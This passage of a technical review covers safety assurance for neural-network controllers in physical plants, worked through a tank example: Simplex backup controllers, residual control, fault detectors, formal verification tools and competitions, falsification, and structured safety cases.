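Phan and colleagues list three ways to carry out the test. The crudest shrinks R by the largest change possible in one step and switches whenever the plant is outside the smaller region, whatever the network proposes. On the tank, it would switch to the backup at 3.5 m with the valve shut, even if the network were about to open it. If the plant is deterministic, the monitor can instead simulate one step with the proposed action. If the inflow is uncertain, the monitor has to calculate every state the plant could reach in that step.

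The original Simplex design described R with a Lyapunov function, which usually makes R much smaller than necessary, according to Zhong, Lavaei and colleagues (2021) in *Safe-Visor Architecture for Sandboxing (AI-Based) Unverified Controllers in Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems*. Later designs use reachability analysis to enlarge R, but their backup only keeps the plant safe and no longer does the network's job. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) treats this difference between the backup and the network as fundamental to Simplex, since it allows the backup to be simple enough to verify. On a process plant, it also means that production may suffer while the backup is in control.

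A plant can have more than one trusted controller. *Energy-Efficient Control Adaptation with Safety Guarantees for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Wang, Huang and Zhu, 2020) calculates a safe region for each of several controllers and lets a learned policy choose among those whose region contains the current state. The combined region can be larger than any single one. However, the calculation is sensitive to approximation error. For one neural network controller, a simple approximation had an error of up to 0.27 on a scale from −1 to 1, and the calculated safe region was empty. Dividing the state space into parts cut the error to 0.102.

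### Returning control to the network

In early Simplex designs, the backup stayed in charge until someone manually re-enabled the other controller. Phan and colleagues' Neural Simplex Architecture returns control automatically, and retrains the network while the backup runs the plant. The network keeps proposing actions, but they are run only in a simulator, and the training algorithm penalises those that would have taken the plant out of R.

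They tested the design on a simulated rover that had to reach a target among 12 obstacles. The backup controller brakes, turns towards a clear direction and drives on. At the rover's top speed of 0.8 m/s, control passes to the backup if the next step would bring an obstacle within 0.41 m. This allows 0.2 m for stopping, 0.2 m as a safety margin and 0.01 m for gaps between the sensors. Control returns only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 m away.

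The backup took over in 456 of 10,000 runs, which produced about 71,000 retraining updates. Phan and colleagues then tested the network from 1,000 starting positions without the backup, ending any run at its first unrecoverable action.

| Retraining updates | Unrecoverable action | Out of time | Reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 35 | 865 |
| 20,000 | 79 | 49 | 872 |
| 50,000 | 43 | 50 | 907 |
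| 71,000 | 8 | 22 | 970 |

These 71,000 updates helped more than three million more steps of ordinary training, probably because they concentrated on situations where the network had just made a mistake. The obstacles were in the same places during training and testing, so some of the improvement may not carry over to other layouts. The rover still failed in 8 of 1,000 runs, so it still needs its backup controller.

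The second test used a simulated artificial pancreas, which doses insulin for people with type 1 diabetes. Phan and colleagues deliberately undertrained the network. The backup took over during 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600. In 1,000 separate test runs without the backup, the original network always reached an unrecoverable state, while the retrained network never did.

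Insulin cannot be removed from the body once delivered, so the backup controller can only stop the pump. That protects against low blood sugar, the only danger the switching test covers. If the pump stays off too long, blood sugar can rise above the safe range.

Penalising bad proposals seems to be essential. In another experiment, on a pendulum, the training program replaced each unrecoverable action with the backup's action, and the network learned only from the replacement. Networks trained this way made an unrecoverable move in all 1,000 test runs, while networks penalised for their own proposals made none. Koenighofer and colleagues' advice to credit the action the plant carried out may therefore be poor if the network must later operate without its shield.

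Retraining during operation conflicts with TR 5469, which allows it only for AI that cannot affect a safety function. The Simplex guarantee still holds after retraining because it doesn't depend on the network, but a retrained network could trigger the backup more often. A cautious operator could record the rejected proposals and retrain during a maintenance stop.

### Accepting a bounded risk

If random disturbances can be arbitrarily large, no state is recoverable with certainty. Zhong and colleagues' Safe-visor architecture therefore lets the designers set a maximum probability η of breaking the safety rule within a fixed period. Its backup, the safety advisor, always chooses the action that makes a violation least likely. A supervisor checks each of the network's actions in two steps:

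1. It checks that a simplified model of the plant, which runs alongside the real one, would still track it closely. If not, it rejects the action.
2. It estimates the total risk as 1 − (probability of having stayed safe so far × probability of staying safe if the plant takes this action and the advisor controls it afterwards). If the result is above η, it rejects the action.

Suppose η is 1% for a day's operation of the tank. If the risks already taken add up to 0.6% and a new action would add 0.5%, the total would be about 1.1%, so the supervisor rejects the action. A shield that allowed up to 1% risk at each step, regardless of earlier risks, would accept it.

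Zhong and colleagues simulated an electric motor that had to keep its speed and current within limits for seven minutes. A deep reinforcement learning controller alone broke the limits in all 100,000 runs. With the supervisor and advisor added, the motor stayed within the limits, and the learned controller still chose 84.73% of the actions. The test was hard because the learned controller had to hold a speed less than 2% above the lower limit for part of each run.

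The permitted risk was 0.1% per seven-minute run. For a motor in continuous use, this would allow a violation about every five days, so a hazardous process would need a far smaller η. The calculation also grows exponentially with the number of state variables, as it does for a shield.

*Sandboxing (AI-Based) Unverified Controllers in Stochastic Games* (Zhong, Cao and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to disturbances chosen by an opponent and tested it on a real quadrotor that followed a ground vehicle. In simulation, the supervisor accepted about 70% of a random controller's actions. On the real quadrotor, it accepted only 2.5% of a learned controller's actions along one axis and 8% along the other. The learned controller performed worse there than in simulation because its training model did not match the hardware. The safety limits held, but the advisor supplied nearly all the commands.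 Reports of good results from a learned controller with a backup should therefore also include how often the learned controller was in control.

### Adding a correction to a conventional controller

In residual control, the conventional controller stays in charge and the network adds a correction to its output:

valve position = conventional action + learned correction

A cap on the correction can provide a guarantee without a switching test. In the earlier example of the tank with a fast valve and a proportional controller, suppose the correction is limited to 0.005 m³/s in either direction. At 3.25 m the conventional controller commands an outflow of 0.035 m³/s. The network can reduce this to no less than 0.03 m³/s, which still matches the highest inflow. The same reasoning gives a lower limit of 1.75 m, so a tank that starts between these levels stays between them whatever the network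 does. However, the network can move the settled level by only 0.25 m. If the conventional controller has an integral term, that term will also gradually cancel any lasting correction, as it would a disturbance.

Abbas, Chasparis and Kelleher (2023), in *Specialized Deep Residual Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning-Based Controller*, tested residual control on the Tennessee Eastman process, a common benchmark that simulates a chemical plant with 41 measurements and 12 control inputs. They add the two actions without a stated cap, so their design has no comparable guarantee.

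In their first experiment, the controller operated one feed valve during a partial loss of that feed. The researchers trained the network on a 65% disturbance and also tested it at 70%, close to the point where the plant shuts itself down. The scores are averages over ten runs, and a score closer to zero means a smaller deviation from the setpoint.

| Controller | 65% disturbance | 70% disturbance |
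|---|---|---|
| PID | −17.71 | −23.54 |
| Network alone | −2.58 | −12.25 |
| PID plus network | −1.85 | −6.25 |

At 65%, the PID controller's contribution fell to zero once it and the network had settled. At 70%, the network alone could not restore normal flow, and the PID controller supplied the missing correction. This is good evidence that a conventional controller can help outside the training conditions, although the step from 65% to 70% is small. The scores also exclude the initial phase in which the two controllers were adjusting to each other.

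The advantage almost disappeared when the network received all 41 measurements. The PID controller scored −14,942 and the best combination −14,274, an improvement of 4.5%. A plain residual controller scored −21,845, 46% worse than PID alone. The successful versions used a statistical model to detect abnormal conditions, and the network trained and acted only in those conditions. A version that replaced the PID controller in abnormal conditions, instead of adding to its output, scored −14,364, so detecting those conditions mattered much more than adding the two actions.

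This arrangement is close to the reverse of Simplex. The PID controller handles normal operation alone, and the unverified network contributes when conditions become abnormal. Better control may help most in those conditions, but mistakes are also most dangerous there and training data are scarcest. A hazardous plant would still need a switching test or a cap.

*Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Processes* (2024) describes a related design in which the network only sets the gains of a PID controller built into the policy. This design tracked setpoints better than a fixed PID controller or an ordinary learned policy, particularly in conditions it had not been trained on.

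### Detecting unfamiliar conditions

The switching test, like a shield, can miss a fault that its model leaves out, such as a stuck gauge. Some designs therefore also switch to the backup controller when the sensor readings or the plant's responses look unlike those in training.

*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compared eight such detectors on a simulated lunar lander with nine kinds of fault. It measured how many normal readings each detector would wrongly flag if its threshold were low enough to catch 95% of abnormal ones. It also measured how long each detector took to raise an alarm at its own preset threshold. The table shows the best result in each column, and these results may come from different detectors.

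| Fault | Normal readings flagged | Steps until first alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Random sensor noise | 0% | 0.1 |
| Sudden shift in the readings | 0.6% | 0 |
| Stronger response to every action | 17% | 27 |
| Response that gradually grows stronger | 49% | 81 |
| Stuck actuator | 51% | 32 |
| Stronger response to one action only | 76% | 146 |
| Delayed readings | 85% | 73 |

Corrupted readings are easy to detect, but changes in the plant are much harder. With one reading every ten seconds, a 17% false-alarm rate would mean about one false alarm a minute. A higher threshold reduces false alarms but misses more faults. The detector that was best at ranking abnormal readings above normal ones had a threshold above anything seen in normal operation. It took an average of 272 out of a possible 334 steps to raise an alarm, and it never detected the stronger response to a single action.

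Small changes are even harder to detect. The 17% figure is for a lander whose state changed 2.2 times as much per step as it should. When the change was only 30% larger than normal, the same detector flagged 56% of normal readings. A change of about that size was enough to destabilise Agyei and colleagues' learned controllers. The plants differ, but the comparison suggests that a controller could become unstable before a detector reliably detected the change.

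*Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that false alarms can cause unnecessary shutdowns or teach operators to ignore alerts. Its new detection signal gave no advantage over simpler ones.

An unfamiliar reading may also be harmless. In *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) changed the gravity, pole length and pole mass for a network trained to balance a pole on a cart. In many runs, the pole stayed up even though the data looked nothing like the training data. They argue that a monitor should predict safety violations directly. Theirs predicts the next five states, calculates the smallest safety margin among them and raises an alarm if that margin is too small given recent prediction errors.

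In tests on a simulated car in a corridor, prediction without an allowance for error caught only 40% of upcoming violations under familiar conditions. A standard statistical allowance raised this to 66%, and Lin and colleagues' adaptive version did better in nearly every case. Its guarantee covers only the average over a long period, so errors could still cluster just before a collision.

A warning also has to arrive before the backup needs to act. Suppose the tank's slower valve is shut, the inflow is at its maximum and the level is 3.55 m. A monitor that predicts three steps ahead gets exactly 4.00 m and raises no alarm. One step later the level is 3.70 m, and the backup can no longer prevent an overflow. A monitor that predicts four steps ahead raises the alarm in time.

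### When the backup is the problem

The backup needs as much verification as the monitor. The tank's backup opens the valve to 0.03 m³/s and holds it there, which prevents overflow at any permitted inflow. But if the inflow then drops to 0.01 m³/s, the level falls by 10 centimetres a step, from 3.925 m to below the lower limit in about five minutes. A complete backup has to keep the level within both limits, and its recoverable region has to account for both.

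The backup controller also has to fail independently of the network. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) points out that redundant computers remain vulnerable to shared design faults, which is why Simplex uses different algorithms for the two controllers. On the tank, different algorithms are little help if both controllers use the same stuck gauge or jammed valve, so the separate shutdown system is still necessary. Since a backup may stand idle for years, operators should hand control to it from time to time to check that it works.

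Some processes have no quick safe state. The rover can simply stop, but the quadrotor cannot stop flying in mid-air, and the artificial pancreas cannot leave its pump off indefinitely. In a reactor that produces its own heat, closing the feed does not immediately stop the reaction, so the backup has to keep cooling the reactor, perhaps for hours. For such plants, R must include only states from which the backup can complete the sequence, with enough coolant and power in reserve.

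Returning control too readily can cause oscillation. Suppose the tank's monitor returns control as soon as one of the network's actions passes the test, and the network always commands the valve to close. After the first handover, the backup stops the level at 3.925 m with the valve at 0.03. The network then closes the valve by one position, its next action fails the test, and the backup opens the valve again. If the inflow stays at its maximum, control switches every ten seconds for a minute while the level rises slowly to exactly 4 m, which is still safe but leaves no margin.

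Phan and colleagues avoid this by returning control only when the plant is well inside R, or when a simulation predicts that the network will not trigger another handover soon. For the tank, the monitor could wait until the level falls below 3 m. A PID backup can also wind up while the network is in control, so engineers should keep its output matched to the valve's actual position.

A shutdown has its own hazards and costs. Closing the tank's feed may cause another vessel upstream to fill, and restarting the plant is dangerous too. A less reliable trigger should therefore lead to a less disruptive response. A detector that raises one false alarm a day would cause 365 unnecessary shutdowns a year if every alarm shut the plant down. If the alarms instead handed control to the ordinary PID loop, performance would drop slightly each time, and operators could investigate while the plant kept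 running.

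## Can a trained network be proved safe?

Filters and backup controllers protect a plant even if nobody has examined the network. Engineers can also examine the network after training and try to prove that it never does anything dangerous. The proof applies only to one set of weights, so retraining invalidates it, but a computer can sometimes produce a new proof within minutes.

A proof can concern a single decision or the whole control loop. For a single decision, engineers choose a set of inputs and ask whether the network picks a bad action for any of them. On the tank with the slower valve, they might ask whether the network always starts to open a shut valve when the level is between 3.5 and 3.6 m. For the loop, they ask whether the plant can ever reach a bad state, for example whether a tank that starts between 2 and 3 m can overflow. Marzari and colleagues call these step-wise and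 multi-step verification, and describe the step-wise tools as more mature.

Checking a network's output in a single state does not show whether the network will keep the tank from overflowing over time. A network that opens the valve at 3.55 m may close it again a step later and let the tank overflow. Another network may give the wrong output when the level is 3.55 m and the valve is shut, but never let the tank reach that state.

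### Checking a single decision

Many networks use a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and applies ReLU to the sum. The network therefore computes a function made up of many linear pieces, and verification is hard mainly because there are so many of them.

Constraint solving is the most direct method. Engineers write the network, the range of inputs and the forbidden output as equations and inequalities, and a solver looks for a counterexample, which is an input that satisfies them all. If the solver can show that none exists, the network is safe for that range. Each ReLU has two cases, one for a positive sum and one for a negative sum, so the small tank network described earlier, with two layers of 64 neurons, has up to 2¹²⁸ combinations, or about 3 × 10³⁸. A solver can rule out most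 of them in bulk, but Marzari and colleagues point out that the problem is NP-hard, and in the worst case the computing time grows exponentially with the network's size.

Bound propagation avoids the separate cases by calculating with ranges instead of single numbers. Consider a tiny network with one input and two neurons:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 1

Suppose an output y of 1.5 or more is unsafe. Each ReLU's output lies between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 and 2. This range includes both safe and unsafe values, so the result is undecided. The network would be safe if the whole range were below 1.5, and every input would be a violation if the whole range were at or above 1.5.

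Branch-and-bound splits an undecided problem into smaller ones. If x is between 0 and 1, the second ReLU is zero and y is between 0 and 1. If x is between −1 and 0, the first ReLU is zero and y is again between 0 and 1. This proves that y stays below 1.5 for every x between −1 and 1.

The first attempt failed because it treated the two neurons as independent, although they can never both be 1. Better tools avoid this by bounding each neuron with a straight line that still contains x:

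ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2

When the lines are added, the x terms cancel, which leaves y ≤ 1 and proves the requirement without splitting. On larger networks, the straight-line bounds are still loose, so tools usually combine them with splitting. They can split the range of an input, as above, or split a neuron into its two cases. PyRAT, a French verifier, splits inputs on small problems and neurons on large ReLU networks.

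### What the verifiers can solve

VNN-COMP is a yearly competition for these tools. Each test consists of a network, a set of inputs, a requirement on the output and a time limit. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, and an incorrect answer loses 150. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) ranked seven tools in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, and Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) ranked thirteen in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. α,β-CROWN won both times. It combines straight-line bounds with branch-and-bound on a graphics processor, and in 2026 it solved 94% of the 3,373 tests in the main track.

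Several of the benchmarks come from control or from related engineering problems.

| Benchmark | What the network does | Inputs | Size | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision | 5 | 300 neurons | 186 of 186 |
| Cersyve | Certifies that a controlled system stays safe | 2–6 | 1,000–4,000 parameters | 12 of 12 |
| LSNC-ReLU | Keeps a simulated drone stable | 6 | 275 parameters | 80 of 80 |
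| ML4ACOPF | Predicts settings for a power grid | 22–402 | 4,000–680,000 parameters | 68 of 69 |
| Nonlinear cruise control | Follows another car | Not stated | Not stated | 50 of 50 |

When researchers first checked the ACAS Xu networks, some proofs took days and others never finished. In 2026, three tools solved every case in the benchmark with a limit of 116 seconds per case. Branch-and-bound helps tools prove more of the requirements. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic verifier that uses straight-line bounds without splitting, proved 54 of the 139 requirements that hold, while the three best tools proved all 139.

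The choice of verification tool makes a large difference. On the nonlinear cruise control benchmark, α,β-CROWN solved all 50 cases and two other tools solved 49, but NNV, a well-established verifier, solved 38%. On LSNC-ReLU, two tools solved all 80 cases and the next best solved nine.

In the cruise control results, at least one of the 50 requirements received both a proof and a counterexample. α,β-CROWN proved 34 requirements and found counterexamples to the other 16, while each of the two runners-up found 17 counterexamples. Rounding probably explains the conflict. Many proofs assume exact arithmetic, but a real network runs on a computer that rounds, and the competition gives full points for a counterexample even if it breaks the requirement only within a tolerance of 0.0001. Such a counterexample does not count against a tool that reports a proof. Engineers can avoid most of these borderline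 cases by proving a slightly stricter requirement than they need.

Errors in the verifiers are a bigger concern. Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. One unfinished tool made 955 such errors, largely because of a last-minute bug, and even α,β-CROWN made one. Vibecheck, which came second, made none, although two researchers built it in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code.

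The scoring can also miss a false proof. On a set of image-recognition networks, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 cases, while the next best tool proved 123. The organisers of that benchmark had removed the cases with easily found counterexamples, so nobody had a counterexample to refute any of ACT's proofs. Those proofs may all be correct, but ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks. An assessor would do well to ask for the same result from two independently written verifiers. Ladner and colleagues suggest a better long-term solution, which is to require each tool to output a proof that a separate program can check.

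Cersyve and LSNC-ReLU can cover more than a single decision because the network each one verifies includes a model of the plant. The tank's equation, next level = level + 5 × (inflow − outflow), could be added after the controller as a linear layer in the same way. A verifier can then check whether a learned barrier or Lyapunov function meets its condition after one step from every state in a region. If it does, the result extends to all later steps. In LSNC-ReLU, however, the drone model is a small neural network that approximates the drone's equations. The proof applies to this approximation, so the approximation error needs a separate bound.

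### Following the loop through time

Without a suitable barrier or Lyapunov function, engineers can calculate the reachable set step by step. They begin with all permitted starting states, find every action the network could choose in those states, and then find every state the plant could be in after one step. That set becomes the starting point for the next step. If none of the sets contains a forbidden state, the loop is safe for as many steps as the calculation covers.

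Small errors can grow quickly because each step starts from the previous result. In the tank with the fast valve and the proportional controller, with an inflow of exactly 0.02 m³/s and a starting level between 2.4 and 2.6 m, the level's actual distance from 2.5 m shrinks by 10% per step. A calculation that keeps separate ranges for level and outflow starts with the level within 0.1 m of 2.5 m and the outflow within 0.002 m³/s of 0.02 m³/s. It therefore has to allow for a high level together with a low outflow, which the controller never produces. This puts the next level within 0.11 m of 2.5 m, so the calculated range grows by 10% instead of shrinking. After 30 steps, or five minutes, the calculation can no longer rule out an overflow, although the real level is within 5 mm of its setpoint.

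A star set prevents this by recording how the quantities depend on each other. It contains all states of the form

x = c + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + αₘvₘ

where c is a centre point, the v's are fixed directions, and the coefficients α satisfy a list of linear inequalities. The tank needs only one coefficient, between −1 and 1. The level is 2.5 + 0.1α and the outflow is 0.02 + 0.002α, with the same α in both. The next level is then 2.5 + 0.1α − 0.01α = 2.5 + 0.09α, which is exactly right.

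Linear operations turn one star exactly into another. A ReLU whose input can be either positive or negative cuts the star in two, so an exact calculation has to track more and more stars. Enclosing them all in one simple shape after each step is faster but adds states that the plant cannot reach.

Tran, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Safety Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Reinforcement Learning Control*, tested the exact and approximate versions of the star method on an emergency brake for a simulated car. The controller, a network with 80 hidden neurons trained by reinforcement learning, took the car's speed and distance to an obstacle as inputs. Older methods based on ranges or polyhedra became useless after two steps. For 50 steps, the exact version took almost 14 minutes and the approximate one under two, with nearly the same result.

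They proved that a car travelling at about 91 km/h, 97 m from the obstacle, would still have time for a full emergency stop at each of the next 60 steps, which span four seconds. In a sample run from almost the same conditions, the car stopped after 8.5 seconds, less than two metres from the obstacle. The proof therefore covers less than half of the manoeuvre and leaves out the end, when the car is closest to the obstacle.

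Tran and colleagues' second study used a nonlinear model of two cars, with six state variables for the position, speed and acceleration of each. The front car brakes, and the one behind has to keep a safe distance for the next five seconds (50 steps). They trained four networks of different sizes to replace an MPC controller, so these networks did not come from reinforcement learning. They divided the front car's possible starting positions into ten 2 m sections and checked each one separately.

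| Size of network | Sections proved safe | Time per section |
|---|---|---|
| 60 neurons | 9 of 10 | 3.5 to 4.4 minutes |
| 100 neurons | 10 of 10 | 4.8 to 6.0 minutes |
| 140 neurons | 7 of 10 | 6.6 to 10 minutes |
| 200 neurons | 5 of 10 | 29 to 64 minutes |

The other sections were undecided. Random simulations found no violation in any of them, so the larger networks may be as safe as the smaller ones. The results do not show whether the networks or the approximations were at fault. An engineer who needs a proof should start with the smallest network that controls the plant well enough.

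Switching equipment in industrial plants complicates the calculation further. Suppose a tank's pump starts at 3.5 m, and at one check the calculated level ranges from 3.45 to 3.55 m. The calculation must then follow one set of states in which the pump is starting and another in which it stays off. If every set spans a threshold and splits in two at each of 20 checks, there can be about a million sets. Merging sets in the same mode reduces the number, but the merged set also includes levels in between that the tank may never reach. As described earlier, no algorithm can settle every such problem, even without a neural network.

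### Proofs without a time limit

A safety proof made with a theorem prover can cover any number of steps. Fulton and Platzer used KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for hybrid systems, to derive the safety checks described earlier. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) applies the same prover to a car that follows another in a single lane. A neural network chooses whether the car behind brakes, holds its speed or accelerates.

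They first prove a theorem about every possible controller of this kind, without reference to the network. It relies on a condition that must always hold:

x + v²/2b + L < y + w²/2B

Here x and v are the position and speed of the rear car, and y and w are those of the front car. L is the length of a car, b is the rear car's guaranteed minimum braking, and B is the front car's maximum braking. Each side is roughly where one car would stop if both braked now. With both cars at 30 m/s, b = 5 m/s², B = 8 m/s² and L = 5 m, the positions must be more than 38.75 m apart.

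The proof shows that the cars never collide if the condition holds at the start and the rear car only takes actions that preserve it. When the network does not brake, the rule also accounts for the distance the car travels before the next decision. The theorem holds for any length of time and allows the braking force and reaction time to vary within stated bounds.

The theorem reduces the question about the whole loop to one about single decisions, namely whether the network chooses a permitted action in every state that meets the condition. The check involves squares of speeds, which most verifiers cannot handle, so Prebet and colleagues used their own tool, NCubeV.

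In 3.6 hours, the tool listed the regions in which the first trained network chose wrongly, and 538 of the resulting examples ended in a crash in the simulator's default traffic. In the illustrated example, braking would have prevented the crash. A second network was also unsafe. The full list of unsafe regions is more useful than a single counterexample because engineers can see where a backup controller has to take over.

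The same approach works on the tank with the slower valve. The shield's formula describes the states from which an overflow is avoidable and the actions that keep it avoidable. For example, when the valve is shut, the network must start to open it at every level above 3.475 m, up to 3.625 m. The valve has nine positions, so the check needs at most nine tests, each with one varying input. If the network passes them all, a tank that starts in one of these states can never overflow, provided the inflow never exceeds 0.03 m³/s. The lower limit needs a similar check.

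Like a shield, the theorem depends on an accurate model, and Prebet and colleagues found that theirs did not match even a simulator. In the written specification, the "brake" action always slows a moving car. In the simulator's default setting, "brake" only lowered a target speed by 5 m/s, so a car travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 sped up towards the new target of 15. The researchers had to train new networks that controlled acceleration directly before the proof could apply. A similar mismatch in a plant, such as a valve signal that means "percent closed" where the model assumes "percent open", would invalidate the safety guarantee even if the proof were correct.

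The network also receives data on up to three additional cars, and the check assumes that each is faster than the car behind it. This rules out cases where traffic ahead traps the front car, but real traffic often violates the assumption.

### The distance to a real plant

Tran and colleagues' closed-loop proofs cover at most six state variables, 200 neurons and a few seconds of driving. The Tennessee Eastman process, the simulated chemical plant described earlier, has 41 measurements and 12 control inputs, and its controller would have to work for months.

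The power-grid benchmark, with up to 402 inputs, looks closer to industrial size. However, each test covers only small changes around one known pattern of electricity demand, and the network makes a single prediction with no feedback. Checking a controller over its full operating range is much harder. Halving the range of each of 41 measurements produces about 2.2 trillion regions, which would take 70 years to check at 1,000 regions a second. Good tools split only where necessary, but they may have to split some regions many times.

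Engineers can simplify verification by using a smaller network. If only four of the 41 measurements affect a particular hazard, they can give those four to a small network that sets limits, and let a separate, unverified network optimise everything else within them. They can also choose a training method that makes verification easier. CORA, a verifier from the Technical University of Munich, can train networks by passing whole sets of inputs through them and rewarding a narrow range of outputs.

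### Statistical guarantees

Sampling avoids most of these size limits. As with a test rig, if a network handles three million randomly drawn inputs correctly, engineers can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than one in a million. A small network can process three million inputs in seconds, and the number of samples needed is the same whether there are two sensors or 400. Marzari and colleagues describe a more refined method, PT-LiRPA, which combines sampling with straight-line bounds to estimate the probability of an unsafe action without assuming a particular kind of sensor noise.

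But an accident can still be likely when the network chooses wrongly for only a small share of inputs. Suppose the tank network chooses wrongly for 0.05% of the levels between 1 and 4 m, a band 1.5 mm wide. If the level settles in that band, the network makes the mistake at every step. Feedback can drive a plant into such a band and keep it there, whereas random samples are spread evenly over the whole range.

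Simulating complete runs solves this problem because the samples then come from the states the controller actually produces, but the result is only as good as the simulator.

Some competition tools also use statistical methods. NNV and its successor n2v include conformal prediction, described earlier, for networks too large for their exact methods. SobolBox, a tool from the Indian Institute of Technology Gandhinagar, estimates the output range from well-spread samples and reports "safe" if the estimate does not overlap the forbidden region. Its developer calls these results "high-confidence but unsound" because the true range may extend beyond the samples, so they should not be counted as proofs.

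### Searching for a failure

In falsification, a program searches for a run that breaks the safety requirement, rather than trying to prove that none exists. Like Zhang and colleagues' tolerance search, it looks for the run with the smallest safety margin. It doesn't need the network's weights, and it works on any system engineers can run or simulate.

Finding a failure with random inputs may take thousands of runs, which is a problem if each run takes an hour on a detailed simulator or uses a real machine. Kötz, Sjöberg and Åkesson (2026), in *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression*, reduce the number by learning from every run. Their program fits a neural network to the recorded behaviour, converts it into an ordinary formula and uses the formula to calculate the input that should do the most damage. It then tries this input on the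 real system. If the system stays safe, the program adds the new data to its records and repeats the process.

They tested the method on a benchmark from the 2024 ARCH-COMP competition, a simulated magnet that a neural network keeps floating at a chosen height. Under two of the requirements, which set different tolerances, the magnet must settle within two seconds after it strays too far from that height. The program broke both requirements in all ten attempts, taking no more than four rounds each time. It changed the chosen height so rapidly that the magnet never had time to settle.

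A third requirement, which describes the magnet's first three seconds in detail, was harder to violate. The program found a violation in only six of ten attempts, each limited to ten rounds, and found nothing in the other four even though a violation existed. The magnet has no switching equipment, which Kötz and colleagues deliberately avoided when choosing a benchmark, so a plant with many pumps that turn on and off would be a harder test.

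Falsification is still a sensible first step, because a single counterexample can save a long proof attempt. NNV searches for counterexamples before attempting a proof. Engineers can also rerun every counterexample they find, along with nearby variations, after each retraining, since a network that passes one exact case may still fail when the inflow is slightly higher.

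## How is the evidence assembled into a safety case?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Each piece of evidence, such as a proof about a network, a count of simulated runs or a test of a shutdown valve, covers only a narrow question. The safety case shows whoever decides whether the plant may run how these results fit together and what they leave open. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) traces the idea to disasters such as the Windscale reactor fire of 1957 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. Safety cases are now common in nuclear power, railways, aviation, and oil and gas.

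### Claims, arguments and evidence

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines the three ingredients of a safety case. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the feed valve closes within 10 seconds". Evidence, such as a record of 300 timed closures, establishes trustworthy facts. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. In this example, it would have to explain why closures on a test rig filled with clean water are relevant to a valve that has spent a year in a flammable liquid.

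Engineers split a broad claim into narrower ones until evidence can directly support each one. They often draw the result in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard notation of boxes and arrows that also has symbols for assumptions and context.

Hawkins recommends keeping the risk argument separate from the confidence and operational arguments. The risk argument covers how the design controls each hazard. A confidence argument gives reasons to trust a piece of evidence, for example by showing how closely a simulator matches the plant. An operational argument covers what staff must do once the system is running. He warns that when safety cases mix these arguments, readers struggle to find the core argument about risk.

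### From datasets to plans

The University of York's AMLAS method produces a safety case for a machine-learned component while developers build the component. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, for supervised learning, such as a network that learns to recognise stop signs from labelled photographs. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts it into AMLAS-RL. In each of AMLAS-RL's six stages, the team also writes part of the safety argument by filling in a template.

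| Stage | Main products | What changes for reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Safety requirements for the learned component | Nothing |
| 2. Safety requirements | Requirements that developers can train and test against | They describe sequences of actions, so they overlap with the whole system's requirements |
| 3. Data management | Data requirements and plans for training, internal testing and verification | The plans replace datasets |
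| 4. Model learning | The policy, a development log and internal test results | The log must include the reward function |
| 5. Verification | Results from a separate team | The team follows a plan instead of using a stored dataset |
| 6. Deployment | Integration tests and a log of erroneous behaviour | The log must cover sequences of states |

Stage 3 changes the most. In supervised learning, the team collects separate data for development, internal testing and verification, and can inspect all of it before training starts. A reinforcement learning policy generates its own data by acting, so the team cannot inspect it in advance. The training plan instead specifies the simulator, how each run starts and ends, and what the developers will record.

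The AMLAS criteria for data are relevance, accuracy, completeness and balance, and AMLAS-RL applies them to the simulator and the training plan. For the tank, relevance would mean that the simulated gauge has the same delay as the real one. Accuracy would mean that the simulated valve responds as the real one does, completeness that the inflows cover the full range, and balance that training returns often enough to levels near 4 m.

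A separate team writes the verification plan, and the developers are not allowed to see it while they work. If they knew the tests, they could train a controller that passed them without being safe in other situations.

### A vehicle that was sent back

Imrie and colleagues demonstrate the method on a simulated delivery vehicle with two driven wheels. It must reach a goal in a space with eight unsafe zones and one obstacle, all in random positions. The network receives 48 range readings and sets the speed of each wheel, and the battery lasts 250 time steps. A hazard analysis found that about 20 steps in unsafe zones could put the cargo at substantial risk, and that recovering a damaged vehicle would endanger the people sent to fetch it. The vehicle must therefore:

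- reach the goal before the battery runs out, with a probability of at least 0.6
- spend no more than 20 steps in unsafe zones
- hit the obstacle with a probability of at most 0.1

The developers trained the network for 500 runs and tested it on 1,000 more. The verification team ran 500 ordinary trials and another 250 in which the vehicle started 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle. The team also used 5,000 runs to build a simplified probabilistic model, which it analysed with a model checker.

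| | Internal tests | Ordinary verification | Started near obstacle | Model checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
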